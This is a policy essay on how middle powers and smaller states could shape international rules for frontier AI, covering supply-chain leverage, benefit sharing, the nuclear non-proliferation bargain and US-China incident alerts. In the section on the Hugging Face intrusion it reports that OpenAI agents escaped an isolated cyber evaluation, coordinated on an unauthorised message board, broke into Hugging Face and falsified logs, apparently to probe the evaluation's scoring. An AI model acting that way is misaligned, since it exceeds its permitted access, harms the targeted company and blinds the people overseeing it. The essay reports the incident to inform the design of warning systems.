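If the United States and China agreed on limits for frontier models, every other country would have to live with rules it didn't help draft. Middle powers have the best chance of changing that, because Washington and Beijing need things from them. Most middle powers, a group that includes countries as different as Finland, Singapore, India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), want the same things from a regime: assured access to models and chips, protection from dangers that start abroad, control over their own infrastructure, a say in the rules, and freedom from having to choose between Washington and Beijing.

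### Where these interests come from

In spring 2026, middle powers learned how little they could count on access to the best models. Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and did not release the model to the public. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic instead gave access to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations that it did not name. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute also had access, and the institute published an evaluation in April. The European Union (EU) received an offer of access only after talks. OpenAI also limited the release of its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, but it gave access to the European Commission and offered it to cybersecurity defenders whose identity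 it had verified.

As of early June, the rest of the world had no access to the model, which was the best tool for countries to repair their own networks. This could happen to a country even if nobody was hostile to it. Britain had an institute able to test the model, and the EU had a large market, so having something to offer probably helped. But the companies made these decisions, and an American government could overrule them. Access to chips is no more secure. Singapore is on good terms with Washington, yet the American rule of November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips sent there.

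Middle powers need protection from foreign attacks and accidents because digital damage spreads far beyond its target. Chatham House cites the malicious code that disrupted hospitals across England in 2017. The code hit the hospitals by accident and reached more than 200,000 computers worldwide before a researcher found a way to switch it off. AI agents could cause the same kind of harm without anyone intending an attack. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained his country's support for international safeguards by arguing that they need cooperation because the risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

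A government also wants to know that its hospitals, banks and power grids will keep running if a foreign supplier changes its terms. Canada is spending money to reduce this risk. Before its autumn budget, it announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Canadian AI company, and Prime Minister Mark Carney said Canada would not wait for AI's future to be "decided somewhere else" (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

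The evidence that middle powers want a say in the rules comes mostly from diplomacy. Carney has talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Middle powers' actions show more clearly that they do not want to choose a side. Norway helped to launch a global appeal for control of frontier AI and also joined an American-led initiative on technology supply chains.

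### Access against strict rules

These interests conflict, and the worst conflict is between access and strict rules. When Anthropic withheld Mythos, it kept a dangerous tool from criminals, but also from most of the world's defenders, who could have put it to good use. A regime that required developers to hold back dangerous models would make such exclusions routine. Each middle power would like to be one of a small number of holders of these models, but they cannot all be.

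A regime could reduce the conflict by sharing what a model finds without sharing the model. A trusted operator could run the model on software used in many countries and send every member the fixes. Members would get much of the protection, but they would still depend on the operator to look for the flaws that mattered to them and to report everything it found.

Open weights sharpen the conflict between keeping access to AI and preventing its misuse. A government that has downloaded a model can run it for as long as it has the hardware, whatever Washington, Beijing or the developer later decides. No contract protects a country as well against being cut off. But a criminal can download the same model and remove its safeguards. A middle power that campaigns for strict limits on open weights would, if it succeeded, weaken its own best protection against losing access.

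Strict rules can also delay access to new models when only some countries adopt them. If one market requires months of testing and another requires none, a developer can release its model earlier in the market without testing, or skip the other altogether. Middle powers that want mandatory testing therefore have a strong reason to make it international, so that they do not get models later than other countries.

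### The Call for Control

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is the broadest statement so far of what middle powers want. The leaders of Finland and Norway launched it on 21 September 2026. Its 22 signatories came from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland (whose president and prime minister both signed), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the UAE.

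The signatories made three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
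3. UN member states should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The demand on companies mainly serves the interest in protection, since testing can catch a dangerous model before it reaches anyone. The demand on governments also serves protection, and it helps somewhat with access. It would give countries the means to evaluate models, but nobody promises them the models or the chips to run them. The proposed institution would give members a say in the rules. The text barely addresses control over national infrastructure. On not choosing sides, a signatory risks little with either Washington or Beijing, because the text criticises neither and does not call for anyone to slow down.

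That caution made the Call easy to sign. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call is not binding and sets no technical thresholds. A signature is therefore good evidence that a government wants to join the discussion, but much weaker evidence that it would accept the burdens of a regime.

None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council signed the declaration. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) also notes India's absence, and DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale "sub control uman"* adds Italy and Poland. Japan and South Korea, which both supply chipmakers with products that are hard to replace, did not sign either. The day after the launch, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States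 rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

ChannelNews suggested that the absent governments did not necessarily oppose the idea and that some may have wanted to lead their own initiative. Later events fit this reading for France and Britain. France convened governments and companies in Paris on 9 November, and Britain plans to pursue AI standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

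The Call remains open, but its clearest gain in support came through the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the Call among the efforts it builds on. Five of the declaration's nine signatories (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had already signed the Call. The other four (France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) had not been among the Call's first signatories. The declaration gave the Call's backers more influential partners, but it commits its signatories to less than the Call proposed. The Call proposed an institution, while the signatories in Paris agreed only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". They also placed developers under standards that national authorities set or recognise, which fits Takaichi's view that countries may differ.

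Nine companies signed too, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The US Treasury secretary attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but the United States did not sign. The companies' signatures may be the most useful result for middle powers, which could get commitments from American developers that they could not get from the American government. The developers promised to disclose known risks and to build ways to shut down their models. Policymakers recognised the need for clear legal responsibility when large-scale harm crosses borders, which a country worried about foreign accidents would ask for.

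None of this is enforceable. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French presidency's announcement, and Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that such promises fail without regulators to follow them up. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta did not sign. If signing became burdensome, the companies that had signed would be at a disadvantage to those two and would have a reason to drop out.

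### What each could withhold

Middle powers would get more than promises if they could impose serious consequences for refusing their demands. Several of them supply something that frontier developers need, but any that used this leverage would also harm its own interests.

| Holder | What it could withhold | Main cost of withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines, spare parts and servicing | Lost sales and American retaliation |
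| Taiwan | Fabrication of the most advanced chips | Damage to its relationship with its main protector |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Lost exports and a quarrel with its military ally |
| Gulf states | Energy, building sites and capital | Loss of the chips and models they get in return |
| EU | Access to its market | Late or missing models |
| India | Access to its market | Late or missing models, and slower growth |

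The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only commercial supplier of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. Refusing to sell new machines would take years to reduce the world's supply of chips, because machines already in factories would keep working. Withholding parts and servicing would reduce it sooner. But ASML's machines contain American components, so the United States could respond by cutting off ASML's supply of them.

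Taiwan's leverage would take effect faster and be more dangerous to use. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's, and a halt would stop new deliveries within months. But Taiwan relies on the United States to help deter a Chinese attack, and few demands about AI would be worth risking that support. TSMC is also building factories in Arizona, which will weaken Taiwan's position over time. And because Taiwan is not a UN member, an institution created by UN member states would probably leave out the place with the most control over the supply chain.

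AI chips are of little use without high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep them working. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it. If South Korea withheld supplies, the American company Micron, which also makes this memory, would gain customers but could not quickly make up the shortfall. South Korea would also lose some of its most valuable exports and anger the United States, whose troops help defend it.

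The Gulf states have less leverage, because money and electricity are available elsewhere. The UAE is hosting a large data centre for Stargate, an American-led AI infrastructure project. If it withdrew, developers would lose time and cheap power, but the UAE would probably lose its supply of American chips. Gulf governments can still bargain over each new project before construction starts, when they can most easily ask a developer to accept safety conditions.

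The EU and India could restrict AI developers' access to their markets. The EU's position is stronger because it already has an AI law and the officials to apply it. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, thinks the Call distracts from this power. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the US government could restrain leading developers now by enforcing existing laws and holding them liable. He is right that enforcement would be faster, but the EU can enforce its laws on a developer only through the developer's business in Europe, and a company that expected a decisive advantage from its next model might give up that business for a while. India has a huge number of potential users, but developers probably earn less from each of them,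 and its government would find a long boycott hard to sustain because it wants AI to speed up growth.

If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea withheld lithography, fabrication and memory to enforce an AI limit, American developers would lose far more than Chinese ones, because export controls already keep the best of all three from China. Washington would see the move as help for Beijing, even though the middle powers meant to avoid choosing a side. They could try to even out the pressure by offering China supplies in return for restraint, but the United States would use its control over components to stop them.

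### Alignment, sovereignty or a coalition

A middle power's simplest strategy is to align with a major power. It offers that power or its companies something they want, such as public data, energy or favourable treatment, and gets models, chips or investment in return. The United States makes such deals mainly through Pax Silica, which it launched in 2025 to secure supply chains for AI, semiconductors and critical raw materials and to protect sensitive technologies. The Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* gives economic security, value creation and closer political dialogue as Norway's reasons for joining. China offers an alternative with cheap open-weight models and its own AI organisation.

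The case for aligning with the United States or China is that middle powers will not break the two countries' dominance, so they may as well get good terms. Chatham House accepts that this has merit but doubts that alignment provides much safety. An aligned country has no guarantee of getting the newest models in a crisis, and a new data centre does little for its cyber defence. Alignment also weakens a country's leverage, because one that has joined an initiative to keep supplies flowing will find it harder to threaten to stop them.

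Sovereign AI means that a country can influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House research paper, recommends four ways to gain more of this control. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a major power, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. Sovereignty in this sense does not require independence, since aligning with a major power is one of the options. The paper considers some dependence on American and Chinese technology unavoidable.

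This makes sovereign AI a sensible way to protect infrastructure. A hospital system that can switch between a Canadian model, a French one and a downloaded Chinese one is hard to coerce by cutting off access to one of them, even if none of the three is the best available. But sovereign AI is a poor way to reach the frontier. Canada's $1.6 billion is a large sum for Cohere but small next to the budgets of the leading developers, and Cohere would still need foreign chips. Sovereign AI also does not reduce the risk of an accident in another country's laboratory. If many countries did succeed in building frontier models, a regime would have more developers to monitor and more governments with a national developer to protect.

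The most ambitious strategy is to form a coalition that deters anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Researchers proposed such an agreement among middle powers in late 2025. Members must first give up the dangerous research themselves and let each other check that they have, because nobody would take their demand seriously if they ignored it. They then agree in advance which actions by an outsider would trigger a response and what each member would withhold. As more suppliers and markets join, the threatened losses grow, until even a major power does better by accepting the limits than by racing. The coalition lifts the restrictions on any country that joins and submits to the same checks.

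Deterrence works if the major power expects to lose more than it gains by racing. This means pC must be greater than G, where G is the expected gain from racing, C is the loss from being cut off from the coalition's supplies, and p is the probability that the coalition really withholds them. The coalition can make C large because it includes the suppliers described above, but it will find it harder to make p high.

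Adding suppliers who can each halt chip production alone makes it more likely that nobody does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are three such suppliers, that a halt is worth 4 to each, and that a supplier loses 1 by acting. A supplier that acts is sure of 3. One that waits gets 4 if either of the others acts, and nothing if neither does. If each supplier waits with probability q, waiting is worth 4(1 − q²) on average. The suppliers are indifferent between acting and waiting when this equals 3, which gives a q of one half, so the probability that all three wait is one in eight. With two suppliers, the probability that both wait is one in sixteen, and a single supplier would always act.

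An agreement can fix this by naming who acts and making the others share the loss. If the three split it equally, each ends up with about 3.7, which is better than acting alone. But the loss from retaliation may be far greater than 1. If the Netherlands or Taiwan expected to lose more than 4, it would never act without compensation, and no payment from Canada or Finland could replace American protection for Taiwan. The real suppliers are also less interchangeable than those in the example, so the coalition could not simply pass the task to whichever had the least to lose.

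Timing is another weakness of withholding supplies, which stops new chips from arriving but leaves those already in data centres running. Breakout time is the time a state that abandons a rule needs to gain a dangerous advantage. If that is six months and a shortage takes a year to have a serious effect, the state would gain its advantage first. The coalition would therefore have to act well before it had clear evidence, when its members would be least willing to accept the sacrifices.

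Chatham House proposes a more modest approach, which it calls coordination. The international network that links the EU, the UK, Kenya, Japan and others on AI risk would share information about threats and support rapid response teams across borders. Countries would negotiate as a bloc with AI companies, which want customers to trust them and want to avoid system-wide failures. Switzerland, Singapore or the UK could host emergency talks if the official channel between Washington and Beijing broke down. This would not stop a major power determined to race, but it serves middle powers' interests in protection and a say in the rules, and it relies on commitments they have shown they will make. The suppliers could save their leverage for narrower demands that neither Washington nor Beijing would want to fight over for long, such as early warning of a dangerous model.

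### Rules without the major powers

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) show how far middle powers can get alone. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in 2024. At the second, around 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action". At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration, but the United States and China did not. The declaration affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged testing, risk assessment and clear chains of command.

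The middle powers kept military AI under discussion for three years and agreed on more specific principles than before. But they lost the support of the only major power that had endorsed their earlier text, and more than half of the governments attending declined to sign. In Krasner's terms, they produced norms, but the two states whose conduct matters most to military AI had not accepted them.

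The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting is close to what the middle powers had been asking for, though there is no evidence that the summits brought it about. It suggests that Washington and Beijing may agree with each other on an idea they declined to sign on to in a larger group. Middle powers may therefore do better to draft language that the major powers can borrow than to focus on the number of signatures.

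## What smaller states would need

Most states have neither a frontier AI developer nor a product that frontier developers cannot do without. This section calls them smaller states, though some have large populations. They include Nigeria and Bangladesh as well as Barbados and the Maldives, because all four mostly use AI made elsewhere and none could do much to slow its development by withholding supplies. Smaller states matter more once a model exists and people want to run it, copy it or use it in an attack.

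### How smaller states can weaken a rule

An AI company could avoid regulation by setting up in a country without AI rules and renting a data centre there. Shipowners already do something similar, since they can register a ship almost anywhere. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the world's largest ship registers by tonnage because they offer low taxes and convenient terms. Few smaller states have enough chips and electricity to train a frontier model, but running a finished one takes far less of both. A country that could never host the training could therefore still host a business that sells access to a stolen model, or to one without safeguards. Distributing open weights would take only a server that offers the file for download.

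Smaller states can also be entry points for attacks on others. In 2016 thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and sent forged payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept some of its reserves. They tried to transfer nearly $1 billion and stole $81 million without breaking into the New York bank's systems. If AI makes security flaws easier to find, more of these indirect attacks will be worth trying.

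Smaller states also supply the votes that make a rule universal. Early in 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Such votes cannot compel the United States, but a government that has voted for a rule will find it harder to dismiss that rule as a great-power arrangement when asked to close a data centre.

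### The case for leaving them out

A sceptic could reply that a few states control the inputs needed to build AI, so a regime can ignore the rest. The UN panel's first report estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15% (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). If those two countries and the main chip suppliers agreed to limit training, no smaller state could break the limit today.

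The sceptic is right about training limits for now, but all other countries together have the remaining 10% of computing power. If the total doubled every year and the shares stayed the same, those countries would have as much as the United States has today in just under three years (0.1 × 2^2.9 ≈ 0.75). Much of it would belong to middle powers, and the chip suppliers could intervene. Even so, a limit fixed at today's frontier would soon be within other countries' reach.

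The argument is much weaker for rules about finished models. A training limit covers most of the danger once the biggest developers accept it, whereas a ban on hosting a dangerous model can fail if one country refuses. This is the strongest reason for universal participation, though it also lets the last countries to join demand large concessions. Even universal participation comes too late once weights are published, so a rule on open weights has to bind developers before they release them.

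Some smaller states control an input to AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September the Democratic Republic of the Congo linked AI infrastructure to its critical minerals, including cobalt. But most cobalt goes into batteries, so withholding it would hurt carmakers more than AI developers. A better reason to include smaller states is that, if the regime offered them nothing, they would be left to whichever power offered them something. They can turn to China's AI organisation, and Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined the American-led Pax Silica in June.

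A regime could therefore begin with a few states, as long as it starts bringing in the others before dangerous models become cheap to run.

### What they ask for

Two UN bodies give the best evidence of what smaller states want. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess existing research each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, companies and civil society. The UN counted delegations from 163 countries at the first one, in Geneva in July 2026. The next is in New York in May 2027, and Tanner and colleagues note that the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

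Smaller states most clearly want to use AI for development. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that speaks jointly with China, told the Dialogue that AI is "first and foremost, a development issue". The Maldives wants people on distant islands to get the same public services as people in the capital. In the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Nigeria told the General Assembly that "we refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia". Asking for help takes little effort, but several governments have also acted themselves. Rwanda has set up a national AI agency, and Zimbabwe has adopted an AI strategy.

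Smaller states say less about defence against attack. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that the statements in Geneva contained very little about a forum to stop AI from threatening peace or security. Belize's prime minister did warn that poorly governed AI could "expose critical systems", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Past attacks on smaller states show the need more clearly. In 2022 Costa Rica declared a national emergency after criminals disabled its finance ministry's tax and customs systems, and it relied on foreign help to recover. A regime should offer protection against such attacks, but its designers shouldn't assume that protection without help for development will persuade governments to join.

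A government that buys AI from abroad also needs to know whether the product is safe, and the seller is a poor judge of that. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, calls for institutions that can "test, evaluate and verify AI systems" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The UN panel meets part of this need by reviewing research. In September it published a brief on loss of control, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). But the panel declines to recommend policies, so it cannot tell a health ministry whether to buy a particular model. Its independence is also open to dispute. Ukraine abstained in the vote on its members because Russia's nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

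Smaller states would also need obligations that they have the money and staff to meet. Indonesia, which has more diplomatic weight than most of these states, gave the Dialogue the slogan "capacity before compliance", according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The Maldives has about half a million people and would struggle to staff a regulator that could question OpenAI. Even attending meetings is a burden, and in April the Group of 77 (2026) asked for travel support for delegates from developing countries. A regime could reduce the burden by matching duties to what a country hosts. Every member might name an emergency contact and promise to act against dangerous operators, while inspections of large data centres would fall only to the countries that host them.

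Finally, smaller states want an equal voice, and they suspect that limits on AI will become a way to keep them out. Pakistan took the calls for slower development seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". But the United States is unlikely to accept rules written by a UN majority, since it called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Smaller states might settle for a guaranteed role in drafting the rules and a share of the seats, depending on how voting works.

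However, these governments don't form a single bloc. Argentina opposed regulating AI in advance, while Türkiye called for a UN convention. China, one of the two countries whose lead the others worry about, helps shape the Group of 77's joint statements.

### Benefits in exchange for restraint

Benefit sharing means that states with a technology give others some of its advantages. In a security regime, the recipients follow certain rules in return. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) found this exchange in the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes, which both support members' peaceful work in the field. Smaller states have no frontier models to give up, so in return they would turn away companies that want to escape the rules, act against attackers on their territory and report serious incidents.

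Suppose a country could earn H a year by hosting a forbidden business, and would lose benefits worth B a year if the regime caught it. If the chance of being caught is p, the country does better by keeping the rule when pB is greater than H. With H at €10 million and p at one half, B has to be more than €20 million. Any help the country would get anyway doesn't count towards B. Most smaller states will never have the chance to host such a business, so H is close to zero for them and modest benefits should be enough. The regime would need to offer more to the few with cheap electricity, good connections and a government willing to take the money.

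### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the best-known exchange of this kind. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires all other members to do without nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, taking account of the needs of developing areas. Article VI commits every member, including the five, to negotiate towards disarmament.

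Non-nuclear states did receive some benefits through the technical cooperation programme of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which supplies equipment and training for work such as treating cancer with radiation and controlling insect pests. In the mid-2020s, the programme's main fund had an annual target of close to €100 million and served about 150 countries and territories, or roughly €650,000 each per year. In the example above, a benefit of that size would not change the decision of a country that could earn €10 million by cheating.

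Critics call the bargain unequal for several reasons. Members must pay the dues that fund inspections, but their contributions to the technical cooperation fund are voluntary. Inspections, which nuclear powers care about most, therefore have firmer funding than the help that developing countries were promised. The five nuclear-weapon states still have more than 10,000 warheads between them. Access to technology has also been narrower than Article IV suggests. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of the most sensitive equipment even to states that have kept their promises. In 2008 the group exempted India from its usual conditions, which gave India access to nuclear trade while it kept its weapons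 and remained outside the treaty.

The exporters had good reason to be cautious, since the Indian test showed that civilian nuclear help can end up in a weapon. But their restrictions also applied to members that had given up the bomb and had not broken anyone's trust. AI developers could treat smaller states the same way if they promised access to models and then withdrew it from everyone after one country misused it.

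Withdrawing benefits from a single violator has not worked especially well either. In 2007, after the UN imposed sanctions on Iran, the IAEA suspended or restricted about 20 technical projects there. Iran kept enriching uranium, which it evidently valued more than the projects.

Even so, nearly every state has joined the NPT, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. The most likely explanation is that states benefit more from their neighbours also giving up nuclear weapons than from technical aid. Smaller states would gain less from each other's restraint in AI, because few of them fear that a neighbour will build a frontier model. Shared technology would therefore have to be a larger part of the benefit of joining an AI regime than it has been in the nuclear one.

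### What could be shared

The best benefit for a regime to offer would be valuable to the recipient, safe to hand over and easy to take back, but none of the main candidates meets all three criteria. The table below includes compute credits, which are rights to use a set amount of processing power in someone else's data centre.

| Benefit | Does it spread dangerous capability? | Can a violator lose it? | Who would pay? |
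|---|---|---|---|
| Model access through an online service | Some, if the developer's screening fails | Yes, at once | Developers, or governments buying access for others |
| Open weights | Yes, if the model is dangerous | No | Developers, who already bear the training costs |
| Compute credits | Some, since users could train or run harmful models | Yes, but it keeps any models it has made | Owners of data centres, mostly American, or donors |
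| Defensive tools | Little from repairs, more from tools that find flaws | Only future updates | Wealthy states and software companies |
| Testing services | Little, if testers keep dangerous details secret | Yes | All members, through a common budget |
| Money | Little directly | Only before payment | Donor governments |

Smaller states, like middle powers, want access that no supplier can cut off. The South Centre asks for more open-source AI for this reason, and Tanner and colleagues report that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "locked-in" access for developing countries. The regime's enforcers want the opposite, because a benefit that nobody can take away gives a country no reason to keep the rules after receiving it. A reasonable compromise would let the regime suspend access after a finding of serious violation, under a procedure agreed in advance, but forbid suppliers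 from suspending it over unrelated disputes. American companies could promise not to do so only if the US government agreed not to overrule them.

Defensive tools should not be part of the exchange. If a regime stopped repairing the software in a violator's hospitals and banks, it would leave open the kind of entry point it exists to close. An attacker can study a repair to learn what flaw it fixes, which is a reason to deliver repairs everywhere quickly.

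It is also worth giving every country at least basic testing services, which are cheap because many countries can use the same results. Regional centres could adapt the tests to local languages and uses. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* lists 14 countries in a UN network of AI capacity-building centres, including Ethiopia, Rwanda, Senegal and Trinidad and Tobago. A government would probably trust a centre it helps to run more than a foreign company's assurance.

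That leaves model access and compute credits as the main things to exchange for restraint. Both are useful for development, and a supplier can cut off both remotely. Compute credits are riskier, so a regime could start with small amounts and check what large users do with them. A civil-society statement summarised by CADE proposes a "CERN for AI", a public computing facility for developing countries modelled on the physics laboratory that many states share near Geneva. Shared ownership would reduce dependence on any one company, but the facility would still need American chips, and its host country could switch it off.

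Countries need power supplies and skills to use the credits. Money would help them build both, but there is very little of it so far. Pakistan and Zimbabwe support a proposed UN fund for AI. In July Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that the fund would not exist before September and that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Giving 130 countries €5 million a year each would cost €650 million a year, more than six times the target of the IAEA's fund. If donors won't pay that much, they could at least pay for benefits and inspections out of the same dues, which would avoid the IAEA's split between compulsory and voluntary funding.

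## Information sharing: who must warn whom, of what and how fast

A government that learns of a dangerous model can protect other countries only if it tells them. Sharing warnings requires less of states than the other three functions, because a government can warn a rival without limiting its own AI or admitting inspectors. The United States and China have also made more progress on this function than on the others, but they have not yet designed most of it.

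### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the proposal to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026 and left chip export controls out of it, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). After the summit in Washington that week, the two governments published nearly identical sentences. In the American fact sheet, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), uses "AI incidents".

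According to the fact sheet, the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (SI), but China's list of eight points doesn't mention this. The difference could matter in a binding text, because an official who took the term in its usual sense, AI far beyond human ability, would never have anything to report.

Neither text defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the governments also haven't made public who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent came closest to stating a rule in November, when he described a direct way for each government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. That would cover an American model in an American data centre, but it is much less clear who would have to send the warning if a criminal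 in a third country ran a Chinese open-weight model.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November did not publicly settle any of this, and Trump gave no details of the "joint guardrails". So far there is only an agreement to build the channel.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger for a warning would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. OpenAI's agents had already done this in July 2026, when they escaped a cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose users include many Chinese developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about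 700 of them joined the attack. VOA also reported that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. So for nine days after the attack began, nobody who knew about the intrusion knew that it was an accident.

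If the agents had broken into a similar Chinese platform, Chinese investigators would have found hundreds of coordinated intruders working from American computers and covering their tracks, which is how a state's hackers behave. If Beijing had asked Washington for an explanation on 16 July, the US government would not have had one. A working hotline would not have helped, because nobody yet had the facts to send over it. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, a motive that a foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to guess and might not believe.

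In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche raised the same worry about an intrusion into sensitive infrastructure. He wrote that it was "unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other" that no deliberate attack was under way (quoted in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

### Three earlier warning systems

States have built warning systems for other dangers, and their records show which parts of the design matter most.

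| | Washington-Moscow hotline (1963) | Nuclear accident convention (1986) | International Health Regulations (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a state must report | Nothing | Accidents whose radiation may cross a border and endanger health | Events that meet two of four criteria, and a few listed diseases |
| Whom it must tell | Nobody | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | The World Health Organization (WHO) |
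| Deadline | None | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessing the event |
| Can outsiders find out anyway? | Sometimes | Usually, with radiation monitors | Often, from doctors, news and travellers |

Washington and Moscow set up the hotline because messages between their leaders had taken hours to deliver and decode during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. It was a teleprinter link, and neither side had to send anything. It proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why American aircraft had suddenly taken off towards the eastern Mediterranean. That worked because Johnson knew what his aircraft were doing and wanted the Soviet leaders to know it too. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) titled their analysis of the planned AI line *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of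 talking*. The hotline's operators had such a habit, exchanging test messages every hour.

States adopted the nuclear convention five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, but Moscow announced an accident only on the evening of 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish power station had picked up the fallout. The convention requires states to warn others, lists the facts to include and requires contact points that can be reached at all times. Its weakness showed in 2017, when monitors across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied having had an accident and no state sent a notification. The amounts were probably too small to endanger anyone abroad, so Russia may not have broken the rule, but other countries learned about the release only because they could measure it.

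The health regulations have the most complete design of the three, but they failed to produce prompt warnings about Covid-19. The WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the Wuhan health authority's website. It asked China for information the next day and got an answer on 3 January, although the regulations require a first reply within 24 hours. Chinese laboratories had worked out the virus's genome by then, but it became public only when one team published it on 11 January. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. Many governments did little for weeks after the WHO declared an emergency on 30 January.

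In Wuhan the police had reprimanded a doctor for warning his colleagues, so the information was delayed inside China before any delay in reporting it to the World Health Organization. States that report promptly can also suffer for it. When South Africa announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of countries stopped flights from the region within days. The designers of an AI regime should expect both problems.

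### Defining a reportable incident

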